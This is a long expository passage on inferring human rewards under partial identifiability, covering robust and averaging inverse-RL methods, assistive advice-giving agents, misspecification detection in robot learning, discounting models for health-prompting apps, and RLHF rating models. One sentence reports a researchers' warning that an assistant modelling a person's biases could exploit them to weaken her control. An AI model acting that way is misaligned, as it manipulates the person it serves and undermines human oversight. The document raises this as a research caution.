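An analyst who wants the best worst-case payoff buys the gift card. One who wants to minimise her largest regret buys X, where regret is how much worse a present is than the best one she could have bought had she known the right explanation. One who thinks the second explanation is 80% likely and wants the highest average payoff buys Y. Both explanations fit the observed choices perfectly, so an analyst cannot use those choices to decide which rule to follow.

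The rules also need payoffs on a common scale, which the choices don't provide. The analyst supplied one by assuming that the gift card is worth the same under both explanations.

### Reporting the whole set

An analyst who only has to report her findings can list every value that fits the data. Econometricians call this set identification, and Charles Manski developed much of the theory from 1989 onwards. Suppose an app asks 1,000 users whether they want reminders, and 420 of the 600 who reply say yes. If the analyst assumes nothing about the other 400, the share of users who want reminders could be anything from 42% to 82%. Surveying a million users with the same response rate wouldn't narrow the range, because its width is the share who didn't reply. With 1,000 users, allowing for sampling error also extends the range by two or three percentage points at each end.

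Assumptions narrow the range. If the users who didn't reply are no keener on reminders than those who did, the upper limit falls to 70%. If they are exactly as keen, the answer is 70%. But stronger assumptions make the conclusion less believable, which Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility. Reporting the ranges side by side shows readers how much of the precision comes from each assumption.

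Decision-makers often complain that such ranges are too wide to use, and the range from 42% to 82% doesn't even settle whether most users want reminders. A narrower range would be misleading if it rested on an assumption nobody believed, but the decision may need only a weak assumption. Most users want reminders if more than 80 of the 400 silent users do. An analyst who is willing to assume that at least a quarter of the silent users want them can conclude that most users do, without assuming that silent users are just like the others. This approach doesn't help with the present, because the analyst has no weak assumption that would settle whether X or Y is better.

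### Guarding against the worst case

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, apply a worst-case rule to reward functions. They start with the set 𝓡 of all reward functions that fit the person's behaviour and stated preferences. They also define a loss L(*r*, *x*), which is the cost of giving the answer *x* if the true reward function is *r*. Most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward function from the set and treat it as the truth. Lazzati and Metelli instead choose

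*x*\* = argmin<sub>*x*</sub> max<sub>*r* ∈ 𝓡</sub> L(*r*, *x*).

The worst-case loss at *x*\* is the lowest that anyone could guarantee from this feedback. It is called the uninformativeness of the feedback for the task. The earlier test of whether data are sufficient gives only a yes or a no, whereas this number measures how much loss the missing information could cause. When the task is to choose a policy, the loss is the policy's regret, so an analyst following this rule would buy X.

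The Rob-ReL algorithm handles one kind of task, estimating how much more total reward a person would expect from one policy than from another. The feedback can include comparisons between policies or between single runs of behaviour, as well as demonstrations that fall short of the best policy by no more than a stated amount. Each piece of feedback rules out some reward functions. The algorithm searches those that remain for the smallest possible difference between the two policies, *m*, and the largest, *M*. It returns the midpoint, (*m* + *M*)/2, which is wrong by at most (*M* − *m*)/2.

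Both searches are convex problems, so the algorithm can't get stuck at a local optimum that isn't global. It alternates between adjusting the rewards to lower (or raise) the difference and changing the penalties for contradicting the feedback.

With real data, the algorithm has to estimate the policies from recorded behaviour and explore the demonstrators' environments to learn how they work. Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with enough data, there is a high probability that the error in the answer is at most the uninformativeness plus a small margin ε, and that the reported worst-case error is within ε of the correct figure. The amount of data that guarantees this grows roughly with 1/ε² and with the fifth power of the number of steps in the task, so doubling the steps multiplies it by about 32.

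The proof also requires some reward function to satisfy all the feedback by some margin. No reward function can do so if the analyst assumes that a demonstration was exactly optimal, so she has to allow for it being slightly suboptimal.

In a small simulation, a person valued three kinds of object on a road at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, and gave six pieces of feedback. The algorithm had to estimate how much she preferred always steering right to always steering left. The differences that fitted her feedback ranged from −0.62 to 1.02, so it estimated 0.2, the midpoint, with a worst-case error of 0.82. The true difference was 0.39. A method that picked an arbitrary reward function that fitted the feedback could have been wrong by as much as 1.64. The range includes zero, so the feedback didn't establish which policy she preferred. The simulation used the exact policies and transition probabilities,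 so it didn't test how well the algorithm performs with limited data.

Worst-case rules can be too cautious, because a single far-fetched explanation can determine the choice. The gift card has the best worst-case payoff, but it never has the highest average payoff, whatever probabilities the analyst assigns to the two explanations. She can reduce this problem by limiting regret instead of guarding against low payoffs, and by leaving out explanations she has good reason to reject. Some caution is still worth a lower average payoff when a mistake would be hard to undo, which is one reason a designer might plan with a conservative discount rate.

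### Averaging, and the prior it needs

*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) argues that worst-case methods can be "overly conservative" and recommends averaging over all the reward functions that fit. A policy's expected total reward is a weighted sum of the rewards for individual actions. The policy with the lowest average loss over these reward functions is therefore the best policy for their average, though that average depends on the prior.

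Lazzati and Metelli prove that a uniform prior over rewards can favour some policies over others. For example, suppose a person can turn left into a street with one café or right into a street with two. If the prior treats the values of all three cafés alike, she is twice as likely to turn right as left, before anyone has observed her. Lazzati and Metelli regard this tilt as a hidden assumption, but others might call it common sense, since the street with two cafés is more likely to have the best one. Because a prior that is neutral about rewards may not be neutral about behaviour, the analyst has to decide which kind of neutrality she wants.

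Their own prior gives every policy the same weight in the environment where the person was observed. If the person acts optimally, the average reward function assigns 1 to the action she takes in each state she visits and 0 to every other action there. This is the reward function from one of Armstrong and Mindermann's useless pairs, in which the person wants to do exactly what she does. If she is Boltzmann-rational, the average reward for an action is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of her most likely action in the same state.

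An assistant that plans with these rewards mostly tries to repeat what the person did. Lazzati and Metelli ran simulations in which the new environment reversed the directions, so the action for moving left moved the agent right. The resulting policies still repeated the original actions where possible. Repeating the person's actions may be a reasonable default for an analyst with no other information, but it gives the assistant no way to recognise the person's mistakes, so it doesn't meet Christiano's demand for an assistant that does better than a copy.

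The usual objection to averaging is that the prior decides the answer. An analyst can respond by working out how far the prior would have to move to change her choice. In this example, Y has the highest average payoff if the second explanation is more than about 64% likely, and X does otherwise. She therefore only has to defend the claim that the probability is above 64%, not the figure of 80%. Studies of other people in similar settings might support that claim. If reasonable priors fall on both sides of 64%, she should report that the prior decides the answer.

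### Asking, and letting the person decide

The analyst could also ask which present the person would like. If the person always answered correctly, the analyst could get a payoff of 1.2 or 1.0, minus whatever she gave up to ask. She should give up at most 0.14 if she maximises the average with the 80% prior, 0.3 if she maximises the worst payoff, and 0.4 if she limits regret. If the person named the wrong present 20% of the time, the answer would be worth only about 0.05 to an analyst who maximises the average.

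An assistant can learn in a similar way throughout a task by giving advice and watching what the person does with it. In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, De Peuter and Kaski designed an assistant for people who can't state their goals precisely and may not know their own biases. It suggests an action at each step, and the person decides whether to take it.

The assistant assumes that the person first thinks of an action herself, with Boltzmann errors, and then compares it with the assistant's suggestion. The better the suggestion looks to her, the more likely she is to switch. But her biases affect how she judges it, so she may reject good advice.

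After each step, the assistant updates a joint belief about the person's rewards and biases. It then plans by simulating many possible futures, each time drawing a reward function and a set of biases from that belief and simulating how a person with them would respond. It can therefore value a suggestion for what the person's response would reveal as well as for its immediate effect.

In one experiment, simulated people planned a day trip by choosing among 100 places. About half of them refused to consider adding anywhere more than 500 metres from their current route. An assistant unaware of this bias might conclude that someone who rejected a distant museum disliked museums. One that suspected the bias could first suggest a stop on the way to the museum. Over 75 runs, the trips planned with advice were significantly better than those from every rival method once the person had taken 18 actions.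 Assistants that assumed everyone had the bias, or that nobody did, performed worse than the one that inferred whether each person had it.

In another experiment, simulated managers decided how much of three products to make over 50 periods. They planned as if average demand were higher or lower than it really was. The results are means over 20 runs.

| Who made the decisions | Total discounted reward |
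|---|---|
| The manager alone | 123.7 |
| An assistant that first watched the manager | 165.6 |
| An assistant that handed back control when unsure | 163.1 |
| The manager, with advice | 185.5 |
| The manager, with advice and some automated decisions | 175.0 |
| An assistant that knew the true rewards | 187.6 |

An assistant that gave advice did nearly as well as one that knew the true rewards. In the day-trip experiment, the advising assistant inferred people's rewards only slightly more accurately than the other assistants did. De Peuter and Kaski attribute more of its advantage to people's ability to reject bad suggestions than to this accuracy, whereas an assistant that acts on its own carries out its mistakes.

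This protection depends on people recognising bad advice. The simulated people followed the assistant's model of behaviour, and the assistant had to infer only their rewards and biases. The experiments therefore don't show what happens if a real person has a bias that the model leaves out. De Peuter and Kaski also warn that an assistant with an accurate model of someone's biases could exploit those biases to weaken that person's control.

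### Noticing that no explanation fits

All of these methods can fail if the true explanation isn't among the candidates. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives a robot a way to detect this. The robot assumes that the person wants to minimise a weighted sum of features, such as the distance between a cup and the table, and that she makes Boltzmann errors. Robots usually treat the inverse temperature β as known, but this one infers it together with the weights.

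If the robot's model includes the feature the person cares about, some set of weights makes her behaviour look efficient, and the robot infers a high β for those weights. If it doesn't, her behaviour looks nearly random under any weights, and β is low for all of them. The robot can't separate β from the scale of the weights by observing behaviour, so Bobu and colleagues fix that scale to make the values of β comparable.

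When β is low everywhere, the robot's best response depends on its job. A robot working with someone on a shared task could stop and ask what she meant. One carrying out a familiar task could ignore the input. It could also average over β, which reduces the influence of input it can't explain. At β = 0, every set of weights predicts the input equally well, so the robot's belief about the weights doesn't change.

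Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's model included three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When people steered the cup away from the laptop, the robot inferred the right weights with high confidence from ten of the 12 demonstrations. When they steered it away from their own bodies, a distance the model didn't include, the robot's confidence was low for all weights.

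The robot also has to interpret pushes that correct its movements while it works. It calculates the gentlest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount. If the actual push was much harder, the person was probably trying to change something else, so the robot makes a smaller update, or almost none. For example, someone who pushes the arm mostly sideways probably isn't trying to lower the cup.

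A study with 12 people compared this cautious robot with one that learned from every push as if it understood the correction. When the correction concerned a feature that neither robot knew about, the cautious robot's movements were closer to the ones people were asked to teach. When the robots knew the feature, there was no significant difference. Participants noticed less unintended learning with the cautious robot, but they didn't rate it significantly better at understanding or completing the task, which makes sense because ignoring a correction doesn't teach the robot what the person wanted.

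### When an expressive family explains everything

A robot can be confident and wrong if a feature in its model varies with the one the person cares about. When people were in a different position relative to the arm, some of the paths that kept the cup away from their bodies also kept it away from the laptop. The robot confidently concluded from these demonstrations that people were protecting the laptop. Other participants ignored the laptop when choosing their paths, and the robot was less confident when it used all 12 demonstrations.

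Low confidence can also be misleading. When people had to keep the cup close to the table, the best path by the robot's measure dropped straight to the table and stayed just above it. Most people lowered the cup gradually, so single demonstrations scored poorly even though the robot's model included the right feature. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people make errors.

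Expressive families create a more basic problem. Bobu (2020) notes in *Detecting Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Robot Learning from Human Input* that they may always contain some hypothesis that explains the input. As a simplified test, suppose a robot looks for weights under which every push is an improvement, but the pushes actually change its features in random directions. With three features and 20 pushes, the chance that such weights exist is about 1 in 2,700. With ten features, it is 1 in 2. Another 20 pushes would reduce the ten-feature chance to about 1 in 1,900, so the robot can detect misspecification if it gets enough varied data.

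More data won't help if the model family can explain any behaviour. If the planner is free to vary, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, some planner makes even the strangest behaviour look deliberate, so the robot's confidence never has to fall.

Bobu suggests that a robot could switch to a more expressive family when its confidence is low for every hypothesis. The new family may include what the person cares about. But if the robot went from three features to ten after 20 pushes, finding weights that fit would be poor evidence that it had found the right ones.

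## Worked case: timing support for someone who discounts the future

An app that helps a patient through physiotherapy has to keep deciding whether to prompt her. A well-timed prompt may get her to exercise, but one she doesn't need is a nuisance. The app also has to learn what works for her before she loses interest.

A group at Harvard has studied this problem in a series of papers. The first, *Modeling Mobile Health Users as Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shin, Swaroop and colleagues, 2022), represents the user as an agent with an MDP and the app as a second agent that changes that MDP. Nofshin and colleagues developed this idea into a general framework, and the group later studied what happens if the app uses the wrong kind of discounting.

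### An app that acts on the person's MDP

In the framework, the patient plans perfectly, but the best plan in her MDP doesn't lead to her own goal, because she discounts the future too steeply or finds the exercises too unpleasant. The app can change her MDP, but each change lasts only one step. One kind of prompt raises her discount factor, for example by asking her to imagine a future event as if it were happening now. Another reduces the burden of exercising, for example by offering a badge.

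The app plans with an MDP of its own. It gains reward when the patient reaches her goal, loses reward when she gives up, and pays a small cost for each prompt. What happens after a prompt depends on two probabilities:

P(action, next state | state, prompt) = P(action | state, prompt) × P(next state | state, action).

A prompt's effect on recovery depends on how the patient responds to it and how her action then affects her recovery. A behavioural model predicts her response. Without one, the app has to learn separately how she responds to each prompt at each stage.

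### A simple model of progress

Nofshin and colleagues' simple model, chainworld, puts the patient's progress on a line that ends at the goal. At each step, exercising may move her forward, while skipping it may set her back or lead her to give up. The model has 11 parameters, including her discount factor and the strength of each kind of prompt.

If exercising always moves her forward, the value of pursuing a goal *d* steps away is

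γ<sup>*d*</sup>*r*<sub>g</sub> + *r*<sub>b</sub>(1 − γ<sup>*d*</sup>)/(1 − γ),

where *r*<sub>g</sub> is the value of the goal and *r*<sub>b</sub> is the burden of each session, a negative number. Suppose the goal is worth 10, each session costs her 1, and skipping is worth nothing. With a discount factor of 0.5, pursuing the goal is worth 1 from two steps away but −0.5 from three, so she exercises only within two steps of the goal. A prompt that raises her discount factor to 0.8 extends this range to four steps. The app should therefore prompt her when she is three or four steps away. Any closer, she exercises without help, and any further away, the prompt isn't strong enough.

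Nofshin and colleagues prove that the best policy in chainworld always has this shape, although the app may start prompting later if each prompt carries a large penalty. They also prove, conversely, that if the best policy for a more complicated person has the same shape, some setting of chainworld's parameters produces exactly that policy. This covers people who become less likely to quit as they get closer to the goal, and people who may quit for any of several reasons. It also covers people on whom prompts backfire, since the best policy for them is never to prompt.

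Chainworld can therefore be wrong about a person and still be useful for deciding when the app should prompt her. That decision depends mainly on three distances: how close to the goal she must be before she pursues it without help, with one kind of prompt, and with the other. Different parameter values can produce the same distances, so it may be possible to time the prompts without knowing whether a patient skips because she discounts steeply or because she cares little about recovery. But this weakens another argument for the model, that experts can use a patient's fitted parameters to explain her behaviour.

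### Chainworld under low and high misspecification

Nofshin and colleagues tested chainworld on 200 simulated people for 15 episodes each, and reported results only for those who could reach their goal with ideal prompting. When the people behaved as chainworld assumes, the app that used it reached the best possible performance sooner than any alternative. An app that learned by trial and error, without a behavioural model, needed at least 100 episodes to do better than random prompting.

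They then broke the model's assumptions in 12 ways, first mildly and then severely. The next table gives the app's average score in the sixth episode for five of these tests. The app lost 50 points if the person gave up and 1 point for each prompt, so scores closer to zero are better. The best alternative is the highest-scoring of five other methods.

| What the model got wrong | Low: chainworld | Low: best alternative | High: chainworld | High: best alternative |
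|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor varied from step to step | −7.8 | −15.8 | −20.7 | −21.2 |
| Burden varied from step to step | −14.5 | −14.4 | −36.0 | −33.4 |
| People sometimes chose a worse action | −7.2 | −16.0 | −24.3 | −23.4 |
| Wrong distance to giving up | −10.1 | −15.6 | −27.3 | −24.5 |
| Wrong distance to the goal | −21.2 | −15.6 | −35.8 | −24.5 |

Nofshin and colleagues report that chainworld performed best in nine of the 12 tests under low misspecification, although by their published averages it was best in ten. Under high misspecification it had the best average in seven, and several of the differences are small. It was clearly worse than the best alternative only when its estimate of the distance to the goal was badly wrong, so a designer who uses it should take the most care over measuring progress. Even an app with complete information about the person did badly when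 the burden varied a lot, so a better model of the person's planning wouldn't have solved that problem.

Each test broke only one assumption, whereas a real patient would probably break several. The simulated people also discounted exponentially rather than hyperbolically.

### Why hyperbolic discounting is hard to plan with

In *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions*, Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025) asked whether an app should model hyperbolic discounting when the person discounts that way. A hyperbolic model would match the person's discounting, but planning with it is difficult.

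Under exponential discounting, the value of a state is the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the next state. This relationship, the Bellman equation, lets a planner work backwards from the goal and store one value for each state. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) points out that hyperbolic discounting has no constant γ, so the value of a state depends on how far in the future the person will reach it.

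A common workaround treats hyperbolic discounting as an average of many exponential discounts:

1/(1 + *kt*) = E[γ<sup>*t*</sup>], where γ follows a Beta(1/*k*, 1) distribution.

With *k* = 1, every γ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The planner draws many values of γ, solves the MDP for each, and averages the results. Moore and colleagues used 500 draws, which took several orders of magnitude more computation than a single exponential model.

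This average is only approximate. The formula is exact for a fixed sequence of rewards, but each solution assumes the plan that is best for its own γ. Some plans may lead to the goal while others stop at a distractor, and the average includes both even though one person can't follow both. Moghimi and colleagues object that the resulting policy need not be optimal for any fixed objective. They let the plan depend on time, which did better in 39 of 50 Atari games, with a median improvement of 18%. However, their method finds the best plan for someone who commits to it at the start, so it isn't necessarily a better model of a patient who keeps changing her mind.

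### From the mean hazard rate to a safer rate

A simpler option is to choose one exponential rate that comes close enough. The standard choice is the mean hazard rate, which is based on treating discounting as the risk that a reward will disappear before it arrives. If that risk is a known λ per unit of time, a reward at delay *t* has weight e<sup>−λ*t*</sup>. If λ is unknown and follows an exponential distribution with mean *k*, the average weight is exactly 1/(1 + *kt*). Setting λ to its mean instead gives a constant discount factor of e<sup>−*k*</sup> per unit of time.

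Discounting at the mean hazard ignores the chance that the risk is low, which matters most for distant rewards. With *k* = 1, a reward five steps away has a hyperbolic weight of 0.17 but a mean-hazard weight of 0.007.

Moore and colleagues looked for a better exponential rate, one with which the app would never miss a prompt and would send as few unneeded ones as possible. In their setting, the person chooses between a goal worth 1 and a distractor worth less. The app misses a prompt if it would have sent one using the correct hyperbolic model but doesn't using the exponential model. A prompt is unneeded if the app sends it using the exponential model but wouldn't have using the hyperbolic one.

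Suppose the distractor is worth *r* and arrives after *m* steps, and the goal arrives Δ steps later. The person takes the distractor if

*r* ≥ (1 + *km*)/(1 + *km* + *k*Δ),

while an exponential model predicts that she will take it if *r* ≥ γ<sup>Δ</sup>. The model therefore predicts the distractor every time she would take it, as long as

γ<sup>Δ</sup> ≤ (1 + *km*)/(1 + *km* + *k*Δ).

The largest γ that satisfies this condition depends on the two distances, which the app may not know. The strictest case is *m* = 0 and Δ = 1, when the distractor is available immediately and the goal comes one step later. This gives the safe rate,

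γ<sub>safe</sub> = 1/(1 + *k*).

The rate is safe because hyperbolic discounting is steepest at the first step, which multiplies a reward's weight by 1/(1 + *k*). Each later step removes a smaller share, so a model that applies the first step's discount to every step can underestimate the person's patience but never overestimate it.

The app must also predict that the prompt will work, or it might not send it. Moore and colleagues therefore make it assume that a prompt removes discounting entirely, so the person would choose the goal because it is worth more. Whenever she needs a prompt, the app then predicts that she will take the distractor without one and the goal with one, so it sends the prompt.

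The proof assumes that actions have predictable results, that pursuing the goal is no burden, and that the person makes no random errors. It also assumes that the reward for reaching the goal outweighs the penalty for prompting. An app that underestimates someone's patience may predict that she needs a prompt at every step, and so not prompt her towards a distant goal that she would have reached with only a few prompts. In the experiments, the app's reward was 2 higher if she reached the goal instead of the distractor, and each prompt reduced it by 0.1 (0.2 according to the paper's appendix), so this would matter only on paths of about 10 to 20 steps or more.

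The mean hazard rate is also safe in this sense, because e<sup>−*k*</sup> is always below 1/(1 + *k*), but it leads to more unneeded prompts. The next table shows this for a person with *k* = 1 who can have the distractor immediately.

| Steps until the goal | The person needs a prompt if the distractor is worth more than | The safe rate sends one above | The mean hazard rate sends one above |
|---|---|---|---|
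| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.001 | 0.00005 |

When the goal is two steps away, the safe rate leads to an unneeded prompt only if the distractor is worth between 0.25 and 0.33. At ten steps, both exponential models describe the person very poorly, and the app would prompt her for almost any distractor.

### When the app has to learn the environment

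These results assume that the app knows how the person's actions lead to the goal and the distractor, but in Moore and colleagues' experiments the app had to learn this from experience. They generated 1,000 small environments with 8 to 20 states and ran each method five times per environment, for 100 episodes each time. The simulated people discounted hyperbolically with *k* between 0.1 and 5, made occasional Boltzmann errors and found progress burdensome. The app scored 1 if the person reached the goal and −1 if she took the distractor.

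The hyperbolic app used each person's *k* and the true effect of a prompt. The apps with fixed exponential rates used *k* only to set the rate, and they used the largest possible value for the effect of a prompt.

The exponential apps earned more reward than the hyperbolic app, which estimated more accurately how much people valued their options but more often failed to prompt someone who needed it. The apps using the safe rate and the mean hazard rate missed the fewest prompts, and the safe rate also led to fewer unneeded ones. These cautious apps were still selective. The mean hazard app sent unneeded prompts at a rate of 0.075, compared with 0.8 for an app that prompted at every step.

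The mean hazard rate did better than the safe rate for people with a very small *k*, although they are the least likely to need help. An app that learned a discount factor from behaviour did worse than the safe rate when the goal was close, but the gap narrowed as the goal got further away. The safe rate fits distant goals badly. With *k* = 1, an exponential model needs a factor of about 0.70 to match the hyperbolic weight at five steps, but the safe rate is 0.5. Moore and colleagues suggest starting from the safe rate and adjusting it as data arrive.

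### Why the wrong model won

Suppose a person with *k* = 1 can have a distractor worth 0.3 immediately or a goal worth 1 in four steps. The goal is worth only 0.2 to her now, so she needs a prompt. But the app's model of the environment is incomplete and places the goal two steps away. Using the correct hyperbolic formula, the app values the goal at 0.33, predicts that she will pursue it, and doesn't prompt her. The safe rate is the wrong discount for her, but it lowers the goal's value to 0.25, which offsets the error in distance. The app then predicts that she will take the distractor, and prompts her.

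If the app makes the opposite mistake and estimates that a nearby goal is far away, it may send an unneeded prompt. The penalty for that is 0.1, whereas the penalty for a missed prompt is 2. A prompt that would work is therefore worth sending if there is more than a 5% chance that the person needs it. The apps in the experiments didn't make this calculation. They planned as if their current estimates of the environment were exact, apart from acting at random 10% of the time. The safe rate gave them a margin for error that their planning method didn't provide.

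The averaging method may also have made the hyperbolic app more sensitive to gaps in what it had learned. With *k* = 1, a tenth of the discount factors it draws are above 0.9, and the values for those depend on events many steps ahead. Moghimi and colleagues note that heavier discounting generally reduces the errors and variance that come from distant rewards. An app that uses a factor of 0.5 gives little weight to rewards beyond the next few steps, so mistakes about distant parts of the environment affect it less.

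The comparison has a weakness because the exponential apps differed from the hyperbolic one in both their discounting and their more optimistic assumption about how well prompts work. An app that correctly models a prompt as weak may not send it, which may be a mistake if its estimate of the distance to the goal is wrong. Moore and colleagues didn't test a hyperbolic app with the optimistic assumption. They tested an exponential app with that assumption and a discount factor 0.2 higher than the safe rate, and it missed more prompts and earned less, so optimism alone doesn't explain the result. But the experiments don't show how much each difference contributed, or whether a hyperbolic app that accounted for its own uncertainty would have done better.

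### How much of this is about identifiability

Unidentifiability explains very little of the hyperbolic model's failure. Both kinds of discounting have one parameter, so the hyperbolic family isn't obviously more expressive, and the app already had the value of *k*. When Moore and colleagues also gave it the true transition probabilities, it performed as well as an app with complete information. The main problem was therefore a shortage of data about the environment, which would have shrunk as the app gathered more.

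Approximation contributed less to the gap. Using up to 2,000 draws instead of 500 didn't close it, and neither did four other ways of calculating the average. But when the simulated people made no random errors, the hyperbolic app did worse even with the true transition probabilities. A slight error in a value can reverse the predicted choice of someone who always takes the option she values most.

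Identifiability matters more if the app has to learn the discount from behaviour, because low patience and low interest in the goal can look the same. Moore and colleagues suggest estimating *k* with a survey instead. *Step-DAD* (2025), a paper on designing experiments, describes the usual approach of asking people a series of questions, such as whether they would prefer a smaller sum now or $100 after some delay. Its own method plans a sequence of 20 such questions.

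The guarantee fails if the survey gets *k* wrong. If a person's *k* is 1 but the survey puts it at 0.5, the app will use a rate of 0.67 and miss some needed prompts when an immediate distractor competes with a goal one to three steps away. Using the highest plausible *k* would avoid this but lead to more unneeded prompts. A survey about money may also give the wrong *k* for exercise if people discount the two differently.

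### What the simulations leave out

None of these results come from real patients. Nofshin reported in 2025 that a user study of the framework was under way with people learning a language, which also takes effort long before it pays off. The environments in Moore and colleagues' study were small enough for the app to list every state, and each had one goal and one distractor. Their simulated people didn't change their plans as a reward drew near, although such changes are a main reason psychologists prefer hyperbolic models. The app therefore couldn't help people by getting them to commit in advance.

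The results also depend on how bad an unneeded prompt is. Moore and colleagues treat missed prompts as worse, because someone who misses a prompt fails to reach her goal, while someone who gets too many is only annoyed. They also started every episode in a state where the best policy would send a prompt, which made the differences between methods easier to see but favours apps that prompt readily.

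*ComBodied Agents* (2026) warns that too much intervention can be intrusive or paternalistic and can make people dependent on the system. Nofshin and colleagues acknowledge that people may stop responding to repeated prompts, which their framework leaves out. An unneeded prompt today could then make a needed one less effective next week. If we count that as a loss of 0.5 instead of 0.1, the app should prompt only when there is more than a 25% chance that the person needs it, and a model that exaggerates her impatience becomes much less attractive.

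The patient may also not be making a mistake. In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl note that hyperbolic discounting is optimal under a particular assumption about when a task might end. Nofshin and colleagues say that their framework should be used only for people who already have a long-term goal, and that the app must not change that goal.

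### Why the same error can ruin reward inference

These results are compatible with Skalse and Abate's proof that even a slightly wrong discount factor can lead to a badly wrong reward function. Moore and colleagues' app already had the values of the goal and the distractor. It only had to determine whether to send a prompt, and the safe rate pushed its errors in the less harmful direction. An analyst who infers rewards can make a serious error in either direction, and Skalse and Abate require a guarantee that covers every possible reward function.

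The safe rate would be poor for inferring rewards. Suppose a person with *k* = 1 is indifferent between 0.17 now and a goal worth 1 in five steps. An analyst who assumed a constant discount factor of 0.5 would conclude that the goal was worth about 5.3 to her, and one who used the mean hazard rate would conclude about 25. Overstating her impatience helps the app prompt her in time, but it leads the analyst to overestimate how much she wants the goal.

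Moore and colleagues suggest investigating whether some exponential rate would be good enough for IRL. One might work for a goal at a known, fixed distance, but no single rate matches hyperbolic discounting at every distance. Even with the correct form of discounting, behaviour typically leaves a person's reward function only partially identifiable, as Skalse and Abate find in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*.

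## Worked case: learning from ratings of language-model answers

Developers of language models also infer rewards from choices, but here a rater reads a prompt and two finished answers and picks the answer she thinks is better. The developer uses many such ratings to fit a reward model, usually a neural network that gives each answer a score, and then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

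### The rater inside the reward model

The usual behavioural model of a rater is the Bradley-Terry model, which is Boltzmann rationality with two options. With the inverse temperature set to 1, a rater whose reward for an answer *y* is *r*(*y*) picks A with probability

P(A over B) = exp(*r*(A)) / [exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B))] = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)),

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*z*)). If the ratings are independent, their joint probability is the product of these terms. The developer chooses the reward function that maximises its logarithm,

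Σ log σ(*r*(*y*⁺) − *r*(*y*⁻)),

where the sum runs over all ratings, *y*⁺ is the answer the rater chose and *y*⁻ is the one she rejected. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences, and notes that real ratings also reflect fatigue, instructions, expertise and disagreement about values.

For a single pair, the sum is largest when σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)) equals the share of raters who chose A. If 600 of 1,000 raters chose A, the estimated gap is log(600/400) ≈ 0.41.

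The developer can't test the Bradley-Terry model with only two answers, because it can fit any split between them, but with three it can fail to fit. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that the model fits if and only if the odds of one answer beating another are a ratio of two positive numbers, one for each answer. If A beats B with odds of 1.5 to 1 and B beats C with odds of 2 to 1, then A must beat C with odds of 3 to 1, or 75% of the time. If the data don't meet this condition, training converges to the closest Bradley-Terry model in Kullback-Leibler divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears.

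Even a perfect fit doesn't show that raters have these rewards. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the data can also fit without anyone comparing answers, if the preferred and rejected answers come independently from two sources, such as a good text generator and a bad one. An answer's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of the good generator's probability of producing it to the bad generator's.

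### Two groups behind the same 60%

The estimate of 0.41 assumes that everyone in the group values the answers alike and that disagreement is random error. Suppose instead that nobody makes errors, but 60% of the group value A at 0.55 and B at 0.50, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. A still wins 60% of the ratings, so the reward model still scores it higher, even though A's average utility is only 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.33 and B's is 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.70.

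If each person rates the pair once, every rating has a 60% chance of favouring A in both the uniform group and the split one. Adding raters or recording who gave each rating can't distinguish these explanations. According to *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025), developers often combine ratings by majority vote before training, which would remove the 40% of ratings that favour B.

Oddly, random errors would help. If everyone in the split group made Boltzmann errors with an inverse temperature of 5, the majority would pick A only 56% of the time, because they only slightly prefer it, while the minority would pick B more than 99% of the time. Only 34% of the ratings would favour A, so the reward model would rank B first. If the raters were more reliable, with an inverse temperature above about 32, the ratings would favour A again.

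### What standard training does with disagreement

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the ratings but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or the criterion she was told to use. In their example, a college-admissions chatbot learns from mostly wealthy students, who would rather not read about grants for low-income students. Training makes the chatbot mention the grants less, although the few students who need them lose far more than the others gain.

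They prove that if raters see every pair equally often, standard training ranks answers by Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of beating the others. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its count is 0.6. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, so its count is 0.7. The reward model therefore puts B above A, although most raters prefer A. It also predicts that B beats A 58% of the time instead of 40%, a misfit the developer could notice in this example.

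Raters can exploit this rule. If the 60% who like A best falsely rank B last, B's count falls to 0.4 and A wins.

Under mild conditions, the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average utility if hidden context adds independent random variation with the same distribution to every answer's utility. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic algorithm can always recover the average-utility ranking from comparisons with hidden context.

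Later work has refined both results. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) show that the outcome depends on which pairs raters see. In the example with three answers, the reward model ranks A above B if raters see that pair more than twice as often as either of the other two pairs. This matters for Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard built from such ratings, because the site shows new and highly ranked models more often.

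Gölz and colleagues also calculate how much hidden disagreement can reduce average utility. They assume that each person makes Boltzmann errors and assigns every answer a utility between 0 and 1. The next table applies their formulas to two inverse temperatures, assuming unlimited raters.

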